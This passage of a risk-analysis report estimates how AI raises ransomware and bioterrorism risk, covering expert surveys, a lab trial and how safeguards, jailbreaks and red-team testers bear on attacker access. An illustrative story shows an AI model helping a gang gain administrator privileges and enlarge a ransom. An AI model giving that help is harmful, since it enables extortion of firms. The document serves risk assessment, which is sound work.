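Debates about open-weight models have long centred on what to compare them with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an early six-step framework for this. It starts with the threat model, the existing risk and the existing defences, all without open models, before assessing the risk that releasing a model would add and how hard that risk would be to defend against. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for including other AI models in the comparison, because an open model adds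 minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

The opposing view is that this lets the total grow without limit, as in the earlier example of ten releases that each added an acceptable 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" for developers to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their last one. If the total is too high, nobody can recall the open-weight models that contributed to it.

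Each side answers a different question. Suppose that two developers have equally capable open models, and that either model would raise annual ransomware losses from $40 million to $60 million. The first release adds $20 million and the second adds nothing, so the second developer could correctly say that withholding its model would prevent no losses. But if each developer makes that argument by citing the other's model, neither is responsible for the $20 million. The Shapley method would assign $10 million to each. A developer could report two comparisons, one with the models already available, to show what its release changes, and one with a fixed baseline from before AI, to show whether the total has passed a limit.

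### Whether attackers can use the model

All these figures assume that the gangs can get the model to help them. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their cyber study because determined attackers could still get around the leading models' safeguards. They suggest that analysts could later multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

That probability has to multiply the uplift, not the total, because gangs without access can still attack in the old way. If a quarter of the gangs get access, the annual loss is the original $40 million plus a quarter of the $78.8 million rise, or $59.7 million. Applying the quarter to each factor's rise separately gives 105 groups, 22.5 attempts, a success rate of 0.09, a loss of $256,250 per success and a total of only $54.5 million. This is too low because a gang that gets access benefits at every step, which makes access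 another shared cause. If the gangs that defeat the safeguards are mostly the skilled ones, a quarter of the gangs may account for much more or less than a quarter of the rise.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat access as something that costs time. Their hypothetical developer pays a team of testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long it takes. The developer doesn't actually ban the testers' accounts. It tells them when it would have done so and adds the time needed to get a new account to their totals. The annual risk from inexperienced attackers is then

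$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a success, $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model. (As printed, the formula for the second of these uses the success curve for a model without safeguards. This seems to be a misprint, since it would make safeguarded AI look safer than no AI.)

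Suppose 1,000 beginners a year attempt some crime, and half give up after four weeks and half after twelve. The safeguards add eight weeks to the work, so a beginner now needs twelve weeks to reach the chance of success that used to take four.

| | Chance of success after 4 weeks | Chance of success after 12 weeks | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1% | 5 |
| AI without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 60 |
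| AI with safeguards | 0 | 2% | 10 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 55 successes to 5 without completely blocking anyone. But the result depends heavily on how patient the attackers are. If half were willing to spend 20 weeks, the safeguards would prevent far fewer successes. Clymer and colleagues would estimate attackers' patience from a survey of specialists, and they describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The calculation also fixes the number of attempts and the damage from each success, so AI can change only one of the four factors in SaferAI's formula.

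Access can change suddenly after release. If someone publishes a "universal jailbreak", a simple trick that gets the model to answer any request, the delay disappears for every attacker at once. In Clymer and colleagues' example simulation, the risk then takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because attacks take a long time to prepare, so a developer that can respond within a month is in time. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that take only a few requests, or to open-weight models.

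### The same attack told twice

A story can express uplift if the author tells it once without AI and once with it. In the first version, the gang gets into a computer at the kitchen-fittings firm and is still looking for administrator privileges the next morning, when a contractor notices an alert and disconnects the machine. The second version might go like this:

> The gang gets into the same computer on the same night. An AI model helps it gain administrator privileges in two hours, and by morning it has reached the orders, invoices and payroll. The contractor sees the alert too late. The model reads the accounts, finds that a large customer has just paid, and suggests asking for $220,000 instead of the usual $200,000.

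The table of multipliers leaves out the contractor, whose morning check makes the extra speed matter. Specialists need details like this to give good estimates. In SaferAI's first trial, where the scenario was only four sentences long, participants wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how skilled the criminals were with AI and how much time they had.

Two real cases rarely differ only in the AI involved. Jackson and colleagues contrast the extortion campaign of early 2025, in which a person directed the AI closely, with the espionage campaign later that year, in which the AI did most of the work itself. They see a turning point in how attackers use AI. But the first attacker was a criminal and the second was a state-sponsored group, so some of the difference may not be due to the models.

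An invented pair avoids that problem, but its author chooses both endings. The worked example shows how much a single pair can leave out. Assume that AI never makes a gang fail where it would have succeeded, and that the extra attempts fall on firms that no gang would otherwise have attacked. Of the 432 successful attacks a year with AI, 160 would have succeeded anyway, and a pair of stories about one of those would make AI look almost irrelevant. Another 80 would have failed without AI, as in the pair above. The remaining 192 would not have been attempted, so the version without AI would contain no attack.

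## What the estimates of AI-enabled cyber risk did and found

The earlier calculations used invented ransomware gangs and success rates. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published estimates of the annual loss from nine real kinds of attack, ranging from an amateur altering an invoice to a state stealing missile designs. They estimated the losses without useful AI, with the best AI of late 2025, and at a future level they call "saturated", where AI could solve the hardest tasks they had picked from their two benchmarks.

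| Attacker | Target | Method | Estimated loss with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Smaller firms and regional banks | Deceptive emails, then false bank details on a real invoice | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data, such as law firms | Buys stolen passwords, takes data and threatens to publish it | Higher |
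| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Smaller firms | Steals passwords and sells them to other criminals | Higher |
| A gang of ten with up to $1 million | Banks, shops and telecoms companies | Floods a service with traffic | Higher |
| A gang of ten with about $1 million | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | Ransomware | Higher |
| A gang of ten with about $1 million | Firms with hundreds or thousands of employees | Ransomware | Lower |
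| A leading state-level hacking group | A regional electricity company | Cuts the power | Higher |
| A leading state-level hacking group | An electricity company covering several states | Cuts the power | Higher |
| The top unit of a leading state | A large weapons manufacturer | Steals designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Lower |

The two ransomware attacks differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do the two attacks on electricity companies. Murray and colleagues paired them to see whether AI helps attackers move up to larger targets. The nine losses don't add up to the world's total cyber risk, because the team often narrowed an attack to make it easier to estimate. In the ransomware attacks, for example, the gangs get in only through flaws in public websites and devices.

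### Where the baseline comes from

Murray and colleagues set out one baseline in detail, for ransomware against the smaller firms. They went through the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and kept those where a failure would stop the attack. They treated researching the target and preparing the tools as certain to succeed, because a gang that fails at either never starts an attack. Any benefit AI brings to preparation therefore has to be counted in a later step, such as getting malware past antivirus software, and an expert who forgets this will leave the benefit out.

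The hardest steps are running malicious code on the victim's computers (50% chance of success), getting in (60%), spreading (65%) and gaining administrator privileges (70%). Together with the easier steps, they give an attack a 6.4% chance of succeeding. The model covers ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. Each causes a loss of about $800,000, for an annual total of $102 million.

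Most of the $800,000 is the $650,000 cost of recovery. Ransom adds an average of only $165,000, because only 30% of victims pay. This assumes a mean payment of $550,000, which is partly a guess. The security firm Sophos had reported an average payment of $106,000 for firms with similar revenue. Murray and colleagues treated this as a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier Sophos survey. Using $106,000 as the mean instead would lower the annual loss by only about a sixth.

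They also checked whether the gangs' income was plausible. Each gang would collect $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they think work in the trade collected as much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The two figures are close enough to give the ransom estimate some support, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated loss.

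### Nine experts, one attack

To estimate how AI would change this baseline, the team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each made about 50 estimates, discussed them online with professional forecasters moderating, and then revised them. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000. Running it for all nine attacks would have cost about $90,000, which is very little for an AI company, but few people know enough about both AI and computer crime to answer the questions.

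Much of the discussion was about what limits ransomware gangs. Some experts thought the main barriers to joining the trade weren't technical. LockBit, a group that rented its ransomware to others, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang also needs a reputation that victims take seriously, neither of which AI provides. Other experts expected newcomers to work without a partner, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. Experts also disagreed about the number of attacks. AI could do much of the slow technical work, but a gang that attacks more often also attracts more attention from the police.

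Ransom negotiation was among the steps the experts disagreed on most. Some pointed out that older AI models tended to be about equally skilled at all tasks, so a model that programmed well probably negotiated well too. Developers now train models more heavily on technical problems, which makes a high score on hacking puzzles weaker evidence that a model can talk a victim into paying.

Murray and colleagues also report some odd answers. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. The team then tested whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group, by comparing the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between that expert's best guesses and the group average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another,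 and averaged 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it, though they may still have been right.

### Language models in the role of experts

For the other eight attacks, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a malware analyst, an AI researcher and a former intelligence officer. The researchers prompted each character to consider the benchmark task, the baseline and the likely range before giving a final estimate. The characters didn't discuss their answers, because a second round had made little difference in trials. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

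The ransomware attack on smaller firms is the only one with estimates from both humans and language models simulating experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the formula multiplies the quantities together. If their estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the loss per attack had each been 70% lower, their total would have been less than 3% of the humans'. The actual estimates of how much AI increases the total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten.

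The experts' agreement on probabilities is weak evidence that they share a view, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 80% of the time and two experts both expect AI to help, their estimates can differ by at most 20 percentage points, whereas estimates of how many new gangs will appear have no similar limit.

The prompts may explain some of the low figures. They gave each character a bias, and the first character's was to make "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities". The same model played all five characters, which may be why their answers varied less than the humans' did. The characters sometimes expected less help from a model that could solve a harder task, although the prompt specified that such a model could also solve the easier ones.

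Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated experts may have underestimated the total risk. If the same happened with the other eight attacks, the estimated losses for those are also too low. But the comparison only shows how closely the language models' estimates match those of nine people, whose accuracy is unknown.

### What counted as the best AI of late 2025

The team also had to decide which benchmark tasks the best models of the time could solve. This was hard because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty.

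The best BountyBench result Murray and colleagues knew of came from an OpenAI programming agent that had found five of the flaws. In the team's own ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which adds up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the sum past 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of them. They call the procedure imperfect, but on balance they think it probably underestimated the AI of the time, because the public results didn't include newer models.

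Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench puzzles. Among the puzzles at or below that level, the hardest one the simulated experts had made estimates for took the fastest human team 43 minutes. The human experts had considered fewer puzzles, so the researchers had to use one that took 11 minutes for them. The human experts were thus assuming a weaker puzzle solver, but they still predicted a larger rise in losses than the simulated experts did.

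The human version of BountyBench also seems to contain an error. The task it used ranks 13th in the study's text, just inside the limit of 14, but 16th in one of the study's tables. If the table is right, the human estimate for late-2025 AI assumes slightly too much ability.

### How much AI raised the risk

The simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware against smaller firms show how modest most of the individual changes are.

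| Risk factor | No useful AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
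| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The most common total in the simulation was $103 million a year with late-2025 AI and $196 million at the saturated level. The range around these figures is enormous. With late-2025 AI, one simulated total in twenty was below $9 million and one in twenty was above $1.7 billion. (The baseline of $102 million came from simple multiplication, so it isn't directly comparable with either figure.)

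Late-2025 AI raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine attacks, and the estimates were higher still at the saturated level. The estimated loss from phishing by amateurs rose the most. That result deserves less weight than the others, because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The simulated experts' written reasons include AI's existing use in writing personal emails and researching victims, which can't be inferred from a score on hacking puzzles.

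The main cause of the increase in risk varied by attack. In some attacks AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised their chance of success or the damage they did. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause, because the simulated experts expected attackers to run short of infrastructure or worry about getting caught. The increases also showed no consistent pattern by attacker skill, from amateurs to states.

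The paired attacks gave mixed evidence on whether AI leads attackers to larger victims. With AI, more ransomware gangs attacked smaller firms, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed. For electricity companies, the saturated AI added more attackers against the large company than against the small one, but successful attacks increased less for the large company.

SaferAI's researchers also used the human experts' estimates for ransomware to examine where attacks fail most often. Without AI, gaining administrator privileges was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network. With late-2025 AI, spreading was the bigger obstacle. Getting in was the second-biggest obstacle both without AI and with late-2025 AI, but it became relatively less important at the saturated level. If this is right, a firm that spends its whole security budget on keeping gangs out may regret not dividing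 its network into separate parts.

The reversal is fragile, though, because the baseline's best guesses, 70% for gaining privileges and 65% for spreading, would already make spreading the bigger obstacle. The published order probably depends on the ranges around those guesses. In the simulated experts' estimates, at least, the range for gaining privileges extends much lower than the range for spreading.

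Murray and colleagues describe all these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the numbers are more useful for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. The test against human experts gives some support for comparing steps of the same attack, because the estimates for those steps are probabilities. It gives much less support for comparing different attacks, because those comparisons also depend on the quantities that humans and language models disagreed about.

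### Two risks that seemed to fall

The estimates suggest that AI made two attacks less harmful: ransomware against large firms, and espionage by a leading state. One reason Murray and colleagues give is that the simulated experts thought the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The simulated experts lowered several factors slightly, and the small reductions multiplied into a larger one.

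This is hard to believe as a forecast. A skilled attacker who finds that an AI model gets in the way can stop using it, so the loss should return to the baseline and not fall below it. Some attackers might take a while to notice, but the top unit of a leading state presumably wouldn't keep using a bad tool for a year.

The second reason is statistical. The baseline often had a wide, lopsided range, with a small chance of a very high value. The simulated experts saw this range but tended to replace it with a narrower, more symmetric one. Suppose the most likely ransom from a large firm is $1 million, but it could be as low as $200,000 or as high as $10 million. The PERT formula gives a mean of about $2.4 million. A simulated expert then decides that AI would raise the most likely ransom to $1.1 million, with a range from $800,000 to $1.5 million. The mean falls to about $1.1 million, less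 than half the baseline, even though the expert thinks AI helps the gang.

The same effect may have hidden part of the increase in the other seven attacks. In several of them, some factors appear to fall for this reason, but rises in other factors outweigh the falls. The team could test for the effect by having the simulated experts also estimate the factors for a world without AI. Any tendency to give narrow ranges would then affect both sets of estimates equally.

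### A network for phishing

The phishing case study that Jackson and colleagues published in January 2026 starts from a threshold instead of a dollar loss. A model crosses the threshold if it changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, or causes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". They admit that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in companies' frameworks, but they aim to show how a Bayesian network could make such a threshold measurable.

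They first divide attackers' methods into six areas, such as finding software flaws, stealing passwords and deceiving people. Phishing comes under the last of these, and they break it down further into variables:

- how believable the message is
- how well the AI writes
- what kind of attacker is using it
- how often defences detect the messages
- how quickly defenders adapt

Each variable becomes a node with a few possible states. For example, the node for growth in phishing due to AI has four states. Two of the variables describe the defender, which SaferAI's models treat as fixed.

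To turn published findings into probabilities for these states, Jackson and colleagues draw on police warnings, company reports and academic research. In August 2023, for example, Google's security researchers found that attackers made very limited use of generative AI. By January 2025, Google reported that state-backed groups used it for many tasks, including phishing campaigns and research on targets. An analyst can't measure the change in use by comparing these two reports directly, because the first surveyed AI misuse in general, while the second covered only the use of Google's own Gemini. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate phishing because they sell protection against it.

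Where data are scarce, they suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it came from a sample of a certain size. Suppose an expert thinks that 40% of AI-written phishing emails get past a typical filter, and is about as sure as someone who has seen 50 such emails. That opinion counts as 20 successes out of 50. If a test then finds that 70 out of 100 emails get through, the combined estimate is 90 out of 150, or 60%. If the opinion had counted as 500 emails, the same test would have moved the estimate only to 45%. Someone has to decide how many emails the opinion should count as, and when there is little data, that decision can affect the estimate more than the test does.

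The finished network would give a probability for each level of risk, such as low, medium, high or intolerable. Jackson and colleagues offer the case study as an illustration and leave the exact procedure for combining different kinds of evidence to further research.

### Checking the estimates against events

AI models have improved a great deal since the study. According to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, Anthropic reports that large technology companies using its Mythos model found previously unknown software flaws five to ten times faster than before, and more than 10,000 flaws within a month of the model's release. The agent that set the late-2025 level on BountyBench had found five flaws. This suggests that the late-2025 estimates are out of date, but a count of flaws in companies' own software isn't a benchmark score, so it doesn't show whether a model has reached the saturated level, which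 also requires solving one of the hardest Cybench puzzles.

Some of the baseline may be out of date too. Surnow reports that the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and its use in attacks fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. The ransomware gangs in SaferAI's example depend on firms that are slow to repair known flaws. A firm that installs updates once a month could once feel fairly safe, but now it may be exposed for weeks. The time to attack began falling well before criminals had useful AI, so AI can't be the only cause.

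Surnow expects smaller firms to suffer most from AI-powered attacks, at least within the United States, because large firms have more access to Mythos for defence. Only about 50 organisations had access for the first two months, and most of the 200 or so that have it now are large multinationals. SaferAI's ransomware estimates suggest the same conclusion for a different reason, but its models don't include large firms' advantage in access, so the agreement does little to confirm Surnow's argument.

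SaferAI hadn't compared its models with real incident data when it presented the results, though it planned to. Surnow gives losses from single incidents, such as the $19 million ransom that the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid in 2026, but one payment isn't enough to test an estimate of the average annual loss from thousands of attempts.

Even good annual figures would be hard to interpret. With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' most likely recovery cost for a smaller firm was 8% above the baseline. Sophos's surveys, which Murray and colleagues used for that baseline, show the average recovery cost for firms of all sizes falling by almost half between 2024 and 2025. The average ransom had more than doubled in one year and halved in a later one. Changes of that size would hide an 8% effect from AI, and recorded losses could fall even in a year when AI made the gangs more dangerous.

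A better check would use attack details that AI should affect directly. Investigators often know how long a gang took to gain administrator privileges and whether it got stuck. If they also recorded signs of AI use, analysts could compare attacks with and without AI in the same year, when ransom prices and firms' defences were similar. Skilled gangs may adopt AI sooner, so the comparison would have to account for skill, but it would test the estimates for individual steps without waiting for the totals to stabilise.

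## What the estimates of AI-enabled biological risk did and found

Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that terrorists using biological agents killed nine people from 1970 to 2019 and never started an epidemic. An analyst estimating annual risk therefore has no data comparable to the ransomware surveys used in the cyber estimates. Researchers have still tried both methods that SaferAI and its critic argued over. Righetti split an attack into factors and multiplied them, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to estimate the overall risk directly.

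### A lone attacker in six factors

Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. He modelled one threat, in which one to five people, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose such "lone wolves" partly because they are among the attackers least able to do this today, so AI could help them more than it could help a state laboratory. Because his model leaves out states and larger groups, his estimate is a lower bound on total biological risk.

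The formula has six factors:

$$\text{deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

$A$ is the number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment, and $L$ is the fraction who could make a known virus in a laboratory. $O$ is the chance that such a person would also manage everything outside the laboratory, including not getting caught. $R$ is the fraction who would try in a given year, $E$ is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does.

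Righetti then imagines a future AI model that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps such people write attack plans that national security judges score at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams using only the internet scored 3.5.

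| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus ($L$) | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would manage the rest ($O$) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million able people a year ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
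| Annual chance of an epidemic, if one release in five causes one | 0.12%, rising to 0.24% | 0.03%, rising to 0.69% | 0.01%, rising to 0.21% |

The last row is the product of the rows above it and $E$, which is 20% throughout. Righetti's tables label the third row as the chance of being caught or stopped, but the values match the success rates he gives elsewhere. The three groups add up to 0.16% a year without AI and 1.14% with it. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives nearly the same totals, 0.15% and 1.05%.

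The PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk without AI, despite their small number, but with AI the STEM graduates account for 60% of it. In this calculation, AI raises the number of people able to carry out an attack about ninefold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because the newly capable people are less likely than the PhDs to attempt one.

### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

The premise about STEM graduates accounts for only about a third of this increase. If their laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.47%.

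The rest comes from other changes Righetti made at the same time. He assumed that a model this helpful to graduates would also double the PhDs' success rate, and he raised the rate for other people tenfold. These two changes bring the chance to 0.69%. He also assumed that more people would try once they knew AI made success more likely, so he doubled $R$ for everyone except the PhDs. That brings the chance to 1.14%. All these assumptions are reasonable, but a laboratory trial of STEM graduates would confirm only the first change, the one to the graduates' own success rate.

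The second test, on attack plans, doesn't affect the result because Righetti left $O$ unchanged. He expected two effects to cancel out. AI would help people plan, but the people who got through the laboratory stage with AI available would be less able on average than those who had managed it without AI. A company that tested its model only on planning could not use these figures to work out how much a high score mattered.

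Righetti estimates 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and values the difference at about $100 billion. He calls these "expected deaths", which normally means an average, but they appear to be medians of the simulation. As in the ransomware simulations, the average would be much higher. His 90% range without AI runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common lopsided shape that fits this range well, the average without AI is about 8,000. The same calculation gives about 58,000 with AI. Comparing his figures with a limit on expected harm therefore depends on whether the limit refers to the median or the average.

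### The inputs that matter most

The uncertainty in the death toll comes mostly from the factors with the widest ranges.

Two of Righetti's estimates each span a factor of 100. Righetti thinks an epidemic could kill from 100,000 to 10 million people, a range that mostly reflects how much natural epidemics differ. The share of able PhDs who would try in a year could be from 0.03 to 3 in a million. The estimates for the number of STEM graduates and the chance of an epidemic each span only a factor of four.

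The estimate of how many people would try is also the hardest to support. Righetti looked for past terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, and got a rate of about 0.01 per million STEM graduates a year. For comparison, he used 32 attempts to assassinate American presidents in 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. That denominator seems too small. Americans have lived more than 15 billion person-years since the Second World War, and dividing by that would make the rate about forty times lower. Specialists in a survey gave answers as high as 100 per million, and Righetti considered some of their answers unreasonable. This factor is also the probability that an adversary decides to attack, the kind of input that the National Research Council told Homeland Security to stop using.

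To estimate laboratory success, he also needed to know how long attackers would keep trying. From terrorist plots and a survey, he concluded that about a third of those who put in one month would last three months, and 4% would last two years. He checked this against how long people keep to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. For the chance of getting away with the non-laboratory steps, he took his lower bound from 32 presidential assassination plots since the war, two of which injured or killed the target. He took his upper bound from 23 sophisticated heists, five of which failed.

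Righetti's own tests show how the factors interact. If AI raises the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% but not their willingness to try, the median estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If it raises their willingness to one in a million but not their success rate, the median stays below 33,000. If it raises both, the median passes 100,000. A trial can measure the change in laboratory success, but the change in willingness is hard to measure this way because hardly anyone would volunteer.

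He also estimated the effect of an AI model that could help find new and more dangerous viruses. This raises the annual chance of an epidemic only a little further, to 1.3%, but the death toll rises to 52,000 a year because the epidemics become deadlier.

### Eleven people check the model

Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting world events) to read a draft and give their own value for every factor. They then saw the total their answers implied and could give a different one, like the third group in the experiment proposed earlier. Several changed the total, but on the whole their totals stayed close to the formula's.

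Their median chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, somewhat lower than Righetti's figures. Among the specialists, the median chance tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but the median death toll rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These numbers don't contradict each other, because the median answer to each question can come from a different specialist, and no specialist necessarily believed all four.

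The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first, which probably drew their estimates towards his. He accepts this because it gave them more information. Even so, some pairs of reviewers gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap. The reviewers' typical range was also wider for questions further removed from laboratory work, covering a factor of about ten for the number of able people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand for the number of deaths.

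### Asking for the total

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) The institute asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. The specialists then estimated the risk again for each of thirteen things that AI might become able to do.

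One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. The median rose to 1.5% on that assumption, but only to 1.25% on the assumption that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. This is strange, because the second assumption describes far more dangerous abilities than a good score on a written test. Perhaps the specialists took the test score as a sign of other advances too. A formula would have exposed the problem, since putting 50% into Righetti's model for STEM graduates alone gives a much higher risk than putting in 11%.

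The specialists also estimated the risk with two safeguards in place together. AI companies would keep their leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. With both measures, the estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the increase they attributed to AI. Because the estimate covers only the combination, it is of little use to a government that can impose just one of the measures. It also doesn't apply if a capable open-weight model is released, since the first measure requires leading models to stay closed.

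### A capability that arrived early

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which ran the test together.

If the specialists had meant their conditional forecast literally, they should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. There is some evidence that people didn't. Later in 2025 the institute asked 77 people about a slightly broader event in the same year, an outbreak that people cause and that does at least $1 trillion of damage or kills at least 100,000. The median was again 0.3%. This comes from Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

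The two surveys had different mixes of participants, so the difference in their results doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Another explanation is that people see a test as a more important milestone when it seems five years away. Once a model passes and the world looks much the same, they may decide that the test was easier or less relevant than they had thought. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to use "risk rises to 1.5% if a model passes this test" as a release rule, because the forecasters might reject the figure as soon as the rule applied.

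Answers to the later survey also varied widely around the median. A quarter were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. By comparison, the AI capability changed the median in the first survey by a factor of five.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Forecasts of how much AI would help in a real laboratory were wrong in the opposite direction. The second survey accompanied a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 beginners had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, with all the materials but very little instruction. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several leading AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

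The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In groups of about 76, five people (6.6%) did so without AI and four (5.2%) did so with it.

| | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst despite knowing the most about laboratory work, but Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

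With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% range for AI's effect of about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Righetti's premise was an improvement of 10 points, just outside that range. The tasks and participants differed from those in his imagined trial, but it is reasonable to conclude that the models of mid-2025 had not reached his threshold. The result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

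### What the uncertainty does to a risk estimate

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from different tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have more than doubled that chance or cut it by about a quarter.

An analyst could use this multiplier as an input to Righetti's formula. The table below applies it to the laboratory success of all three groups and leaves every other factor at its value without AI.

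| Multiplier from the trial | Annual chance of an epidemic | Median deaths a year | Change in the value of lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.11% | 1,480 | $5 billion less |
| 1 (no effect) | 0.15% | 2,000 | None |
| 1.4 | 0.21% | 2,800 | $7 billion more |
| 2.62 | 0.39% | 5,240 | $28 billion more |

The trial's results are therefore consistent with AI preventing 520 deaths a year, by giving attackers bad advice, and with it causing more than 3,000. The reduction is implausible as a forecast for the same reason as the apparent falls in the cyber estimates, although a beginner might take longer than a state's hackers to notice bad advice.

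The range also depends on whom the multiplier applies to and how many times it applies. The participants were beginners, so the multiplier may not apply to people with PhDs in biology, who account for most of the risk without AI. Applying it only to people without those PhDs narrows the range of epidemic risk to between 0.14% and 0.21%. The multiplier is also for one typical task, but making a virus takes several. If it applied to three tasks in a row, the overall multiplier could be anywhere from 0.4 to 18, before capping probabilities at 100%.

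The 65 forecasters who answered a second time adjusted their estimates of the outbreak risk much less than the formula would suggest. After seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts by then, which can produce agreement even if nobody has learned anything.

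The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others. Given that result, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In Righetti's formula, multiplying everybody's laboratory success by five would multiply the risk by five. The two can be reconciled if beginners account for only a third of the forecasters' 0.3%, which also covered states, organised groups and laboratory accidents. The risk from beginners would then rise from 0.1% to 0.5% while the other 0.2% stayed the same, giving a total of 0.7%.

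### A threshold without a risk estimate

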